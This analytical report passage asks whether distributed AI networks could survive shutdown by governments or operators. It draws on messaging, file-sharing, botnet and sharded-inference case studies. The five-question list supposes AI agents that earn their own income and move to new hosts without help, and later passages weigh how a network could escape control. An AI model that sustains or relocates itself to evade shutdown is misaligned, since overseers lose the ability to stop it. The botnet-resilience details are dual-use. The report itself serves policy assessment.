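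Toth and Oprisa (2026), two developers of decentralized AI, found a tradeoff between training time and model quality. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, they split a small language model into three blocks and simulated a network in which each worker trained one block and had to send in its changes by a deadline. When the deadline was loose enough for 86% of the updates to arrive in time, the model ended up practically as good as one trained with every update, but training took nearly five times as long in simulated time.

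The paper reports that model quality falls sharply once fewer than about 60% of updates arrive. That threshold looks approximate, because a run that received 22% of updates did better than two runs that received 36% and 50% under different network conditions. Still, every run that missed a large share of its updates produced a clearly worse model. The experiment simulated the whole network on one processor and tested training, so it provides little evidence about how well a finished model would work if it lost nodes while answering questions.

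The number of users lost is harder to measure. If Goldsmith and Wu are right that most people won't bother to get round a block, a network loses some users each time it is forced to move. A volunteer network may then lose hardware too, because its users often supply it.

The government also has to fight court cases, commit staff and test the public's patience, and it may give up before the network fails. Much depends on how quickly the part it attacks can be replaced. Somebody can publish a new bootstrap address in minutes, but building a rival to ASML might take decades.

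### Five questions that divide the two sides

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

1. **What does the record of serverless networks show?** The believers need cases in which a network stayed useful, and not merely online, after its founders left or a government attacked it.
2. **Does inference spread over nodes as messages do?** Forwarding a message takes a node almost no work, but answering a question means running a large model. If ordinary machines can't do this together at a tolerable speed, the system will need data centres, which governments can find.
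3. **Who holds the software and the keys?** Thousands of independent nodes give little protection if they all install updates from one developer, or if one person's key can change the rules for all of them.
4. **Who holds the weights and the hardware?** Published weights are very hard to recall, so for open-weight models the dispute is mainly about chips and the companies that rent them out. For a model whose developer has kept the weights private, the developer can still end the service alone.
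5. **Can AI agents sustain themselves?** Until now people have done the repairs, and people get bored, run out of money or go to prison. An agent that could earn its own income and move to a new host without help would remove that weakness.

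## What happened when serverless networks lost their operators or came under attack

According to premises 1 and 2, serverless networks outlive any one participant because nothing they need depends on a single party. These claims can be checked against a fair amount of history.

Losing an operator is a milder test of a network than an attack. A founder who quits or runs off with the money usually leaves the network alone, whereas an attacker who fails at one control point can try another. Tox has certainly lost an operator, but it is much less clear that anyone has seriously tried to stop it.

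### Tox loses its foundation

In 2015 Tox's developers cut ties with the Tox Foundation, which held the project's money. According to the blog post explaining their decision, Tox Project's *Tox Dev Talks*, the foundation's only board member admitted to taking "a loan against the Tox Foundation" and had spent all its funds on himself. The sum was in the low thousands, mostly from Google Summer of Code, through which Google pays people to work on free software.

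He also held three of the project's domains and, the developers said, would not give them back. Another notice, the Tox Project's *Tox situation*, warned that the project's services might be unreliable for some weeks because he had also provided hosting.

The developers moved to a new domain, tox.chat. They also moved a service that let people look up a friend by a short name instead of a 76-character Tox ID. They wrote that development continued without "so much as a hiccup", but they were also asking readers for continued support, which gave them good reason to sound positive.

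This is decent evidence that Tox did not need its organisation. An installed copy of Tox could find other nodes and deliver messages without the foundation, its bank account or the project's website. The developers also seem to have largely managed without the foundation. The Tox Project now describes itself as a group of volunteers with no company or other legal body behind it. It takes no donations as a project, so there is no treasurer who could steal them, and it has no director whom a court could order to act.

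According to the same blog post, the lead developer of qTox had been absent for a while, and the others were considering a move to a colleague's copy of the code. TokTok now maintains qTox. Free software makes this kind of replacement legal and fairly easy if someone is willing to take over.

But nobody was trying to stop the network. The board member kept some money and some domains, and the developers did not accuse him of interfering with anyone's node. Someone who wanted to end Tox could have used the same domains to do much more damage, for example by offering visitors a sabotaged program.

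### What is left of Bitmessage and Tox

No government is publicly known to have tried to take down Bitmessage or Tox, so their survival is weak evidence that they could withstand such an attempt. Governments may have had no reason to try, because both networks appear to be small.

It is hard to say how small the Tox network is. The Tox Project claims "thousands of users" and hundreds of contributors on its website, but the page has no date. According to its Ecosyste.ms listing, a program called *toxcrawler* counts Tox nodes by going through the network's directory and recording the addresses it finds. The listing shows that its author last updated it in January 2024, but gives no counts.

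Tox appears well maintained, and its upkeep is easier to check. The Tox Project (2026) released version 0.2.22 of the core library on 7 February 2026. The release fixed security problems, including a memory error in the handling of video calls, and a bug in how the directory skips nodes that have stopped responding.

Publishing a fix doesn't put it on people's computers. According to qTox's release notes, "a great number of outdated toxcore nodes" hold back new features, such as group chats with moderators. A company that ran its own servers could refuse connections from old versions and force everyone to upgrade within a week. Nobody can do this on Tox, which protects users from a bad operator but also means they have to wait for one another to upgrade.

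Bitmessage is in worse shape. Its last numbered release dates from February 2018, when the developers fixed a flaw that let attackers run code on users' machines. In *Will there ever be some stable tag released?*, a user named Peter later asked whether there would be another. A developer replied that the program had become much more stable and that the problem was packaging it. The project could not build a macOS version, and its 64-bit Windows version was broken. Automatic builds were available, but the developer admitted that the link between each build and its code was "a bit fuzzy". Meanwhile, NixOS, a version of Linux, had dropped Bitmessage because the program's stable release still needed an obsolete version of the Python programming language.

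People disagree about whether Bitmessage is dead. Gonano, in *A Very Technical Look at BitMessage*, calls it dead and says that few peers remain. 711 Spooky Mart (2024), in *PyBitmessage is not dead. Ignore the FUD*, replied to this recurring complaint by pointing to newer versions in development, one in Python 3 and one in Rust, but also asked for someone to help the Python version's maintainer. Neither gives a count of nodes. Ecosyste.ms recorded 152 contributors over the project's lifetime and a change to the original code as late as 20 October 2024, so it had not been entirely abandoned by then.

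Little activity remains on Bitmessage. When one user listed its public discussion channels in 2022, the Bitcoin channel was getting about three messages a week. Another user said somebody had flooded the network with hundreds of thousands of junk messages over a week or two. The network survived and recipients never saw the junk, but every node had to download it, which is the weakness that Schaub and Rossi had calculated.

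Bitmessage therefore supports premise 1 only if "outlives" means some nodes still run. Anyone who wants to use it today has to find a working build and persuade a friend to do the same.

Other serverless projects have trouble with upkeep too. Briar (2026), which makes another serverless messenger, announced on 9 July 2026 that it would make only essential security updates and bug fixes. Its developers had spent years trying to deal with high battery use and an awkward process for adding contacts, and they had no funding. A serverless network can lose its developers this way without anyone attacking it, and its nodes will keep exchanging messages for a while.

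### India's order against Bitchat

Two weeks after Briar's announcement, the Indian government tried to get rid of Briar and two similar apps, Bitchat and Bridgefy. This is probably the closest thing on record to a state attack on a network like Tox.

Bitchat passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth, so nearby users can communicate without an internet connection. It can also send messages over the internet. In July 2026, protesters in Delhi downloaded it in large numbers after losing internet access at the protest site. India accounted for about 85% of the app's downloads between 17 and 23 July, up from about 1% over the previous month. On 23 July, more than 330,000 people in India used the app.

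That day the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry, sent takedown notices to Apple, Google and GitHub, the site that hosts the app's code. CyberPeace's *When Bluetooth Became a Battleground* (2026) reports that the notices covered all three apps and gave the companies three hours. In the notice to GitHub, as Prokerala's *Govt directs GitHub to remove Bitchat repositories citing security concerns* (2026) describes it, officials objected that Bitchat made messages harder to intercept and to trace. They also complained that there was no central provider to ask for users' details, according to The Tech Trace's *The Indian govt's crackdown on Bluetooth-enabled messaging apps that wasn't?*

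The officials had no operator to give orders to, so they went to the companies that distributed the software. Bitchat remained in the Indian app stores well past the three-hour deadline, and within five days its developers had added a way for Android users to pass the app from one phone to another. In early October, around the time of more protests, both stores removed it in India. The New Indian Express' *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (2026) reports that Apple acted on a demand from the IT ministry and kept the app available in other countries. Apple had already removed it in China in April.

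Removing an app from a store doesn't delete it from phones that already have it, and those phones can still pass messages to one another. The removal mainly affects new users, but that may be enough for a government facing a protest, because an app like this becomes useful only when a crowd of people install it within a few days. Android users can still copy the app from a friend, but Apple is much stricter about where iPhone apps come from.

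India is one country, and the app's code remained available to people elsewhere. But even though Bitchat didn't need an internet provider to work, two American companies could make it much harder to get for most of India's 1.4 billion people.

### Napster and its successors

Record companies and film studios fought the longest campaign against serverless networks, in their effort to stop file sharing. Napster was easy to stop because it had a central index, and it switched off its service in July 2001.

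Gnutella had no such weak point, so the copyright owners sued the companies that distributed file-sharing programs. Two of these, Grokster and StreamCast, at first won in court because they could not shut their networks down. The trial judge found that if either company closed and turned off all its computers, its users could keep sharing files with little or no interruption.

The US Supreme Court took that defence away in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It ruled unanimously that a company that distributes a tool with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement its users commit. The justices found evidence of this aim in the fact that both companies had courted former Napster users, neither had tried to filter out infringing files, and both earned more from advertising as more people used their programs. Grokster closed that November.

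In October 2010 a federal judge ordered LimeWire, the company behind the most popular Gnutella program, to disable the program's searching and file sharing. Within weeks somebody had released an altered version without the company's permission. The research firm NPD Group found that the share of American internet users who downloaded music from peer-to-peer services fell from 16% to 9% over the three years to the end of 2010. The court order can explain only part of that fall, because it came at the end of the period and legal ways to get music online had also improved.

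The lawsuits closed companies but not Gnutella, which other programs could still join. They also showed that even when a network has no operator, a court may still be able to reach the publisher of its software. If a company promotes the software for a distributed AI system, the fact that it can't turn the system off won't necessarily protect the company.

BitTorrent, the most successful of these networks, spreads its functions more widely. Many publishers make programs for it. Users find files through search websites and then need the addresses of other people who have the same file. They can get these from a *tracker* (a server that keeps a list), from a distributed hash table like the one in Tox, or from the peers they are already connected to.

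In practice, many people used the servers. TorrentFreak's *Top Torrent Tracker Hits Record Breaking 30 Million Peers* describes one tracker, Demonii, that handled 30 million peers in 2015 on three rented machines. Closing it would have inconvenienced many people, but they could still have found the same peers through the directory. Search websites are more vulnerable. Swedish police seized the servers of the best-known one, The Pirate Bay, in 2006. The site was back within days, and a court later sentenced its founders to prison.

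The best measurements of the directory come from Liang Wang and Jussi Kangasharju and appear in the University of Cambridge's *BitTorrent Mainline DHT Measurement*. In a study published in 2013, eight years after the Grokster ruling, they found 15 to 27 million nodes a day. The number of users grew by about 10% from 2011 to 2012 and then held steady. Many people had believed that BitTorrent was in decline, partly because earlier studies had missed a large share of the nodes.

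About half the nodes in BitTorrent's directory stayed connected for less than 200 minutes at a time, and only 3% stayed for more than 9,000 minutes, or about six days. The directory was therefore losing and replacing millions of nodes every day in normal use, far more than police could seize. The number of users in Japan dropped sharply on the day of the 2011 earthquake but was almost back to normal about 24 hours later.

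An attacker can also disrupt a directory without seizing nodes, by joining with many false identities and corrupting the lists that nodes use to find one another. Wang and Kangasharju found BitTorrent's directory "very vulnerable to simple attacks" of this kind, and they used decoy nodes to detect such behaviour on a large scale. They stressed that they had no proof of malice, and some of the activity may have come from people who only wanted to watch the traffic. BitTorrent evidently coped, which is a better sign than if it had never faced such activity, but this doesn't show how it would cope with a determined attempt to break it.

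### Botnets

Criminals have put great effort into building networks that survive attack. A *botnet* is a set of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely, often to steal bank details or send spam. In older botnets, every infected machine gets its commands from a central server, so the botnet stops working when police seize that server. Some criminals therefore switched to peer-to-peer designs, in which infected machines pass commands to one another.

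In *P2PWNED* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues tested how much this helped. They described each botnet as a graph in which every infected machine was a point, with arrows to the machines on its contact list. Then they estimated the size of all eleven peer-to-peer botnets active at the time.

The researchers looked for infected computers in two ways. They requested a list of contacts from each machine they knew of, then requested lists from those contacts, and so on. This missed computers behind home routers, which don't accept unsolicited connections. So they also added their own machines to the networks and waited for infected computers to connect to them, which revealed many more. Some of the botnets had over a million members.

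Researchers built prototypes of several attacks to measure the resilience of peer-to-peer botnets. The most important was *sinkholing*, in which defenders fill the infected machines' contact lists with addresses they control, so that the machines connect to the defenders instead of to one another. This works better when machines readily accept new contacts. Kelihos was a relatively easy target, and security companies had already sinkholed earlier versions of it, although its operators kept building new ones. Sality and Zeus resisted best, because Sality's machines favoured contacts that had been reliable for a long time and Zeus's machines limited how many contacts they took from any one part of the internet.

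A year later, investigators took control of Zeus anyway. The US Justice Department announced the operation against the botnet, also known as Gameover Zeus, in June 2014. It estimated that the criminals had infected 500,000 to a million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and had stolen more than $100 million.

The FBI worked with police in about ten other countries and with security companies and university researchers. A federal court in Pittsburgh authorised the FBI to cut the infected computers off from the criminals and redirect them to servers the government controlled. Computers that lost touch with their peers could look for new orders at a changing list of web addresses, so the operation had to block those addresses at the same time. The Justice Department also charged a Russian man, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but did not manage to arrest him.

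In July the department reported that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were contacting only the substitute server. Internet providers and owners had cleaned up some machines, reducing the number infected by 31%, but most still had the malicious software. That same month criminals released a new version of Gameover Zeus that no longer used a peer-to-peer design.

This is the clearest case of a coordinated effort shutting down a network that no single operator could easily have shut down from outside. It required a court, police forces, companies that control web addresses and some unusually skilled researchers to act within a short time.

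Gameover Zeus was also somewhat easier for the authorities to shut down than a distributed AI network would be, because the owners of the infected computers were victims who were glad to be rid of the software. Volunteers in an AI network would want to keep it running, and could restore their contact lists or install a repaired program as soon as one came out. Gameover Zeus had no central server, but a gang controlled it, so the investigators only had to cut the gang's connection to the infected machines. A network whose members cooperate by choice has no such connection.

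### Does size protect a network?

Adding nodes makes a network harder to stop if an attacker has to visit them one at a time, but it helps much less if the attacker can use the network to locate them all.

I2P is an anonymity network that hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through other users' machines. Unlike Tor, it has no central directory. *An Empirical Study of the I2P Anonymity Network and its Censorship Resistance* (2018) found about 32,000 active peers a day. It also found that a censor running only ten nodes could learn, and block, more than 95% of the peer addresses that a typical long-term user's program had stored. Blocking more than 90% could make the network unusable.

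Ten nodes is about 0.03% of the I2P network. The attack needs so few because I2P has to share nodes' addresses with other nodes to work, and a censor's node can't easily be distinguished from any other. Censors have more trouble blocking addresses that change often, and people who get a new address privately from a friend. Even so, the result weakens the common view that blocklists are useless against a network with thousands of addresses.

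I2P also came under attack in early 2026. *Attack on I2P* (b10c, 2026) reports that four Bitcoin nodes lost all their I2P connections on the morning of 3 February, while the attack was slowing the whole network. Just before that, the number of I2P peers connected to those nodes had jumped from 19 to 29. In the following days, the nodes could hardly connect through I2P. These are one person's observations from four machines, but the disruption involved no court order, seized server or arrested founder. Bitcoin did not depend on I2P, since its nodes can also connect over the ordinary internet or through Tor.

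Blockchains described as "decentralised" vary widely in size. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (Kiffer, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) measured 36 blockchain networks over nine months, using programs that repeatedly asked nodes for the addresses of others and then checked which ones responded. The networks ranged from fewer than 10 active nodes to more than 10,000. These figures are minimums because the method can't count nodes that refuse incoming connections. Earlier research estimated that Bitcoin has about twice as many of these nodes as reachable ones.

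By these counts, BitTorrent's directory in 2013 was more than a hundred times as large as any of the blockchain networks. A network with fewer than ten nodes may well have no central server, but one lawyer could write to all of its operators in an afternoon.

In some of the networks, Kiffer and colleagues needed to contact fewer than five nodes to discover 90% of the reachable ones. This makes it easy for both newcomers and censors to find nodes. Until recently, nodes in another network, Cardano, could not discover peers themselves and relied on lists from a central source. Even a high node count would not have revealed that dependence.

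Even counting a network's nodes can depend on one operator. For 13 years, the usual source for the size of the Bitcoin network was a website called Bitnodes, which the network did not need to run. Protos' *Bitcoin node counters go dark following Bitnodes expiry* reported that when the site went offline in 2026, other counters that reused its data went down or kept showing an old number. Two weeks later, BitMEX Research offered a replacement that it admitted was much worse.

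The table lists the main cases by the control point involved.

| Network | Who attacked it | Control point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tox, 2015 | Nobody attacked the network; the foundation's board member kept its money and domains | Funds, domains and hosting | Developers moved to a new domain, and the network kept running |
| Bitmessage | No known state attack; at least one flood of junk messages | The capacity of every node | Still running in 2024, apparently with few users; no numbered release since 2018 |
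| Bitchat, 2026 | Indian government | App stores and code hosting | Both app stores removed it in India; existing copies still work, and Android users can share it directly |
| Napster, 1999–2001 | Record companies, through the courts | Central index | Closed |
| Gnutella and similar networks, 2001–2010 | Record companies and film studios, through the courts | Publishers of client software | Grokster closed and LimeWire disabled its program; Gnutella survived |
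| BitTorrent | Copyright owners and police | Search websites and trackers | Some sites closed or moved; 15 to 27 million nodes a day in the 2013 study |
| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Police in several countries, with companies and researchers | Contact lists and fallback web addresses | Criminals lost control of nearly all the infected computers |
| I2P, 2026 | Unknown | Connections between nodes | Network slowed; four monitored Bitcoin nodes lost almost all access through it |

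## Whether a model can be spread over nodes as a message can

Any ordinary laptop can relay a Bitmessage message, but a node in a distributed AI network has to run a large model, or part of one, which takes an expensive graphics card. File-sharing and messaging networks lasted partly because joining them cost almost nothing, so their survival may not show that distributed AI would survive too.

Nodes can divide the work in two ways. In *replicated inference*, every node holds a whole copy of the model and can answer alone. In *sharded inference*, each node holds only some of the model's layers and passes its result to the next node. Sharding lets a group of people run a model that is too big for any one of their machines, but it makes each of them depend on the others.

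### One token through Petals

The best-documented sharded system is Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022). It aims to let people without a data centre use BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes at its normal precision, while the cheapest graphics cards Petals accepts have 8 gigabytes of memory.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce each token, BLOOM runs its input through 70 layers in order. In Petals, volunteers' machines, called servers, each hold several consecutive layers. Suppose Alice wants the model to continue a sentence:

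1. Her computer turns the latest token into a list of numbers and sends it to a server that holds the first layers.
2. That server runs its layers and sends the result to a server with the next ones, and so on down the chain.
3. The last server returns its result to Alice's computer, which works out how likely each possible next token is and picks one.
4. The new token goes back to the start of the chain.

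Alice's computer needs less than 3% of the model's weights to do its share of the computation. Each hand-off carries only a few kilobytes, so a modest home connection is enough. Her program finds servers through a distributed hash table, where each server lists the layers it holds. It then measures the delay to each one and chooses the fastest chain of servers.

Volunteers switch their machines off without warning, which causes a problem that Bitmessage doesn't have. While a server works on Alice's text, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and these results are lost if the server goes offline. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, dealt with this by having Alice's computer keep a copy of everything it has sent to each stage of the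 chain. If a server disappears, her program sends the saved inputs to another server with the same layers, which uses them to recompute the lost results, while the other servers keep their work.

The Petals developers tested recovery from failures on a smaller version of BLOOM, split into four stages, by making hand-offs between stages fail at random. When one hand-off in a hundred failed, the usual method, which restarts the whole text after a failure, did not finish 1,024 tokens within an hour. The Petals method produced 2.17 tokens a second, down from 10.7 with no failures. All four graphics cards were in one computer, so the test did not measure how the method performs over the internet.

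For a more realistic test, the researchers ran the full BLOOM on 14 servers in homes and university labs across Europe and North America. It produced 0.83 tokens a second, or about 1.2 seconds per token. That is slow, but a single graphics card would have taken at least 5.5 seconds per token, because it would have had to load the layers a few at a time from ordinary memory. Three high-end cards in one machine were about three times as fast as the 14 servers.

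Petals also compresses the weights to half their size with little loss of quality, which cuts the number of 8-gigabyte cards that BLOOM needs from 44 to 22. Borzunov and colleagues note that the shorter chain halves the delay and makes a failure less likely. Unlike Bitmessage, which becomes more robust as nodes are added, a single Petals chain becomes more fragile.

### Whether Petals still runs

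The public network worked at first. The programmer Simon Willison tried it in January 2023 and reported in *Petals* (2023) that it ran "exactly as advertised" after he had downloaded an 8-gigabyte part of BLOOM.

It is unclear whether it still does, and there are few signs of activity. The developer of SwarmLLM, a newer system of the same kind, dates Petals' last release to September 2023. In October 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* listing for the project showed a single comment on a reported problem over the previous year and no proposed changes to the code. Petals' *Run large language models at home, BitTorrent-style* page offers models from 2022 and 2023, such as BLOOM and Llama 2. Much better models now run on a single machine, so few people would have a reason to host the old ones.

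None of this proves that the network is dead, because volunteers could still be running old servers, as some people still run Bitmessage. But while the last two Bitmessage users could write to each other without anyone else's help, two Petals servers with 8-gigabyte cards can't run BLOOM on their own.

Although a chain of volunteers runs the model, Petals also depends on a website run by its developers. The site shows which models are available, and Petals servers use it to check that other machines can reach them before they announce themselves as online.

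### How many copies a split model needs

Suppose that *n* nodes each hold a copy of a message, and that each node is online with probability *a*, regardless of what the others are doing. The message is out of reach only if every one of them is offline, which has probability (1 − a)^n. So the chance of being able to get it is

1 − (1 − a)^n

If three nodes hold copies of a message and each is online 90% of the time, the chance that at least one is online is 99.9%. With fifty nodes that are each online only 10% of the time, it is 99.5%. The same calculation applies to replicated inference, because any online node can answer alone.

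A sharded model needs all of its parts at once. Say the model is split into *k* stages and *r* nodes hold a copy of each stage. One stage is available with probability 1 − (1 − a)^r. The model works only if all *k* stages are available, so its chance is that number multiplied by itself *k* times:

(1 − (1 − a)^r)^k

A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 500 gigabytes. The weights alone need 21 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. With one card per stage and each card online 90% of the time, the chances are as follows.

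| Copies of each stage | Cards needed | Chance that the whole model is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 11% |
| 2 | 42 | 81% |
| 3 | 63 | 98% |
| 4 | 84 | 99.8% |

A single chain would be down most of the time, although every card in it is fairly reliable. Three copies of each stage mostly solve the problem, so sharding can work, but it takes three times as many cards. If the volunteers are less dependable and leave their machines on for only half the day, the network needs ten copies of each stage, or 210 cards, to be up 98% of the time.

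These figures also hold only if any copy of one stage can work with any copy of the next. If the 63 cards formed three separate chains that couldn't swap members, the chance that at least one chain was complete would be only 29%. Most of the benefit of the extra cards therefore comes from the kind of rerouting Petals does.

Both formulas assume that nodes fail independently, but a power cut, a faulty update or an order to a large internet provider can take out many at once. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, give the 99.9% figure for three home machines but warn that real failures are correlated. They recommend that a network publish its measured success rates and base its promises on them.

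An attacker can do more damage than random failures because an attacker can choose which nodes to remove. Stopping the 63-card network would require removing only three cards that hold the same stage, whereas erasing a message would require removing every node that has a copy. In a system like Petals, the attacker could find the servers for a stage in the directory.

The network can partly recover from losing cards. Petals servers regularly check whether they would be more useful holding different layers, and if all the servers for some layers leave, others take those layers over. Given enough time to rearrange, the 63-card network could run on any 21 of its cards, and an attacker would have to remove 43 to stop it for good. But a server with a connection of 100 megabits a second, the minimum that Petals recommends, would need about half an hour to download 24 gigabytes of new layers, and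 someone would still have to be offering them. An attacker who could knock out a few cards every half hour might keep the model offline most of the time.

There is also a floor that a messaging network doesn't have. Twenty cards can't hold the model at all, however dedicated their owners are.

### Delay

Distance makes the model slower as well as less reliable. If each of the 21 hops takes 50 milliseconds, the data spends about a second in transit for every token, on top of the time the cards spend computing. Each token must be finished before the next can start, so these delays add up, and faster cards would not reduce them.

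At a second per token, a short reply of a hundred tokens would take nearly two minutes. Many current models produce far more tokens because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded requests to an AI service for researchers in Switzerland. The typical reasoning request produced 1,782 tokens, which would take half an hour at that rate, and one in twenty produced more than about 7,600, which would take over two hours.

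The Petals experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. On twelve simulated servers, cutting the connection speed to a tenth did not change how fast BLOOM generated a short text. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 milliseconds cut the generation rate by more than half, from 1.24 tokens a second to 0.57.

Engineers can reduce the problem by using bigger cards, which shortens the chain, or by having a small model guess the next few tokens so that the full model can check them all in one pass. Mesh LLM's developers report that the second method made their program, which pools graphics cards, 38% faster at writing code. The program also does not split a model with any machine more than 80 milliseconds away.

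Keeping the machines in the chain close together makes it harder to escape control, because machines close enough to work together quickly are more likely to share an internet provider, a power grid and a government. It is hard to make a sharded system both fast and spread over many countries.

Delay slows a single conversation more than it reduces the network's total output, because a stage waiting for one user's token can work on another's. In a Petals test on twelve servers with long delays, eight simultaneous users each got only about 20% less speed than one user alone. A network too slow for chat could therefore still translate a large batch of documents overnight. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) examines Petals' design for a more demanding use, in which people ask short questions and expect long answers.

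### Sharded systems in 2026

Several newer projects have picked up Petals' idea. OpenHydra's *Run AI in a herd, not a data centre* page lists speeds its developers measured with a model split over just two machines. Two MacBook Airs on the same local network ran a 2-billion-parameter model at 6.9 tokens a second, and two data-centre cards on the same cloud network ran a 9-billion-parameter model at 7.3. The speed fell to 1.09 tokens a second when a Mac on home broadband was connected through a relay to a card in an Amazon data centre.

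That is about as fast as Petals was four years earlier, with far fewer machines in the chain. OpenHydra's catalogue lists the 2-billion-parameter model as fitting on a single machine, so splitting it was only a demonstration. The largest model in the catalogue has 27 billion parameters and needs four machines. If too few are available, OpenHydra uses the nearest smaller model it can run. This is a sensible way to cope with missing nodes, but it means an attack could leave the network running but make its answers worse.

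SwarmLLM is further along, though its developer still calls it an alpha version. In September 2026 the developer reported running a 14-billion-parameter model across three machines on two continents, but the project gives no speed for that run. Most of its published speeds are for single machines, such as 29.9 tokens a second for a 3-billion-parameter model on a laptop's graphics card. If a machine drops out during a request, the delay for the user is now seconds rather than minutes.

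The same developer directed the design and testing while Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the code. If one person can now build a successor to Petals this way, losing a project's original programmers matters less than it did when Bitmessage's developers gradually left.

SwarmLLM describes itself as having no central server, but it depends on other people's services for much the same things as Tox does. New users join through a built-in bootstrap node, and machines behind restrictive routers need relays. Updates come from GitHub, and the weights come from Hugging Face or from other users. Losing these services would hurt new users most.

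### Models that fit on one machine

Mesh LLM's developers avoid the weaknesses of sharding by splitting models as rarely as possible. If a model fits on one machine, it runs there, and the network only carries the user's question to that machine and the answer back. Data then crosses the network once each way per request instead of many times per token, so distance hardly matters.

Mesh LLM partly avoids the problem for some larger models too. A *mixture-of-experts* model groups weights into "experts" and uses only some of them for each token. Mesh LLM gives every node the shared core of the model, the most important experts and a selection of the rest. Each node can then answer alone, though presumably with some loss of quality because it lacks some of the experts.

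The best evidence that replicated inference survives the loss of nodes comes from OpenTela, the system behind the Swiss measurements. When Yao and colleagues described it, it had been running for over 22 months and had handled more than 13 million requests for 142 models. Each request goes to one complete copy of a model, which may occupy several graphics cards in the same cluster. Every node keeps its own list of which copies are available where, so the system doesn't depend on a central directory. An earlier version used a central database, which became a bottleneck.

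In one test, the researchers ran up to 64 graphics cards and killed nodes at random while requests kept arriving. The system's throughput rose and fell with the number of surviving copies of the model, and users saw no errors. Sending a request from Frankfurt to a node in Switzerland through OpenTela took only about 3.5 milliseconds longer than running it on the node directly. But if a node fails partway through sending an answer, OpenTela can't resume the answer on another node, and the user's program has to send the request again.

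This is close to how a message survives in Bitmessage, and it shows that AI inference can work that way in daily use. But OpenTela was not designed to resist shutdown by its owners. A new node joins by contacting a bootstrap node, and the other nodes admit it only if the project's maintainers have signed its software. Outside users send their requests through a public entry point. The three clusters that run the models are all parts of Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss centre CSCS. The centre could presumably end the service by itself, even though the software has no central coordinator. A system with many nodes can keep running when machines break, but it can survive an operator's decision to shut it down only if different people own the nodes.

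With replicated inference, people may not need a network at all. Someone who runs a compressed model on a Mac Mini can keep using it even if every other copy disappears. This is stronger protection than Bitmessage or Tox offers, because a messaging program is useless without someone to write to. But the surviving copies would be separate and would not form one system. People without a suitable machine lose access when nobody is willing to serve them, and the models that fit on a home computer are weaker than the largest ones. How many good models people can download depends on the developers who publish weights.

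### Trusting a stranger's answer

Bitmessage nodes can check a proof-of-work with very little computation, but Alice has no such test for an answer from a stranger's AI node. The owner might have run a smaller, cheaper model than the one she asked for, or an altered one. The obvious way to check is to run the same question through the right model, which takes about as much computation as producing the answer did. Even then, a difference may not prove cheating, since honest owners with different hardware can get slightly different outputs from the same model.

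The node's owner may also be able to read her question. In Petals, the servers with the first layers can work out what the user typed. SwarmLLM has an optional mode that runs both the first and the last layers on the user's own machine, which adds a round trip for every token. Owners who can read the questions can refuse the ones they dislike or the ones a government has told them to refuse. Bitmessage's volunteers can't do this because they don't know what they are carrying.

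Unpaid volunteers have little to gain from cheating, but a network that relies on them may not have enough. Petals lets people use the network without contributing a graphics card. Paying contributors would attract more hardware, but also people who want the money without doing the work.

Petals' designers suggested that servers could deposit a pledge, which anyone could claim by proving that the server had returned a wrong result. In *Fortytwo* (2025), several nodes answer the same question and then rank one another's answers, with more weight given to nodes with good reputations. This method doesn't require repeating the calculation exactly, but the network has to generate several answers to deliver one.

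Lin and Zhang propose a cheaper arrangement, the *Open Inference Market*. They don't try to prove that every answer is right. They only try to make cheating a bad bet:

1. Before the job starts, the customer and the worker (the owner of the graphics card) each get a signed record of the model, the price and the deadline.
2. The worker returns the answer, and a receipt goes into a public log.
3. Only then does a public random number decide whether an auditor will repeat the job. The worker can't know in advance, and anyone can check that the operator audited the jobs it was supposed to.
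4. The worker's pay stays on hold for a set time, such as a week. If an audit confirms cheating, the worker loses all the pay that is still on hold, including pay for honest jobs.

Cheating on a job doesn't pay if

p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

Here *p* is the chance of an audit, *d* is the chance that an audit detects the cheating, *B* is any deposit the worker has made, *E* is the pay on hold and *g* is what the worker gains by cheating. The more pay a worker has on hold, the fewer audits the market needs.

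A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day, with a week's pay on hold and no deposit, stands to lose 14,000 payments if caught cheating. If an audit detects cheating 90% of the time, and cheating saves as much as the full price of a job, then auditing one job in 12,600 is enough to deter it. Lin and Zhang double that rate for safety, to about one audit every three days. New workers have little to lose, so the market audits them heavily at first. A worker doing 2,000 jobs a day would go through about 21 audits before having a full week's pay on hold.

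The scheme's weak point is false accusations. If honest workers will tolerate losing up to 1% of their income to mistaken verdicts, Lin and Zhang calculate that the scheme works only if auditors wrongly condemn no more than 0.9% of the honest jobs they check. At an error rate of 1%, enough audits to deter cheats would also drive honest workers away, and a bigger network or a longer holding period doesn't help. Repeating a job on identical hardware may be accurate enough, but home computers have varied hardware, and nobody yet knows the error rate on such a network.

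The calculation also assumes that cheats want money. A government or rival that wanted to ruin the network might be willing to forfeit its pay. At the audit rate above, an established worker that began to send subtly wrong answers would complete about 7,000 jobs, or three and a half days' worth, before an audit could be expected to catch it. Customers might notice sooner if the answers were obviously bad. An attacker could do a lot of damage this way without switching anything off, as with junk messages on Bitmessage.

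Workers also have to earn more than they spend. Lin and Zhang estimate that an owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens at current prices on BeeNet, a live network that they treat as an early version of their market. Electricity for a typical card costs 7.8 cents per million tokens if the card handles one request at a time, and 1.9 cents if it handles enough at once to quadruple its output. So owners make money only when the network is busy. If a ban scared off many of the customers, some owners would probably withdraw their hardware as well.

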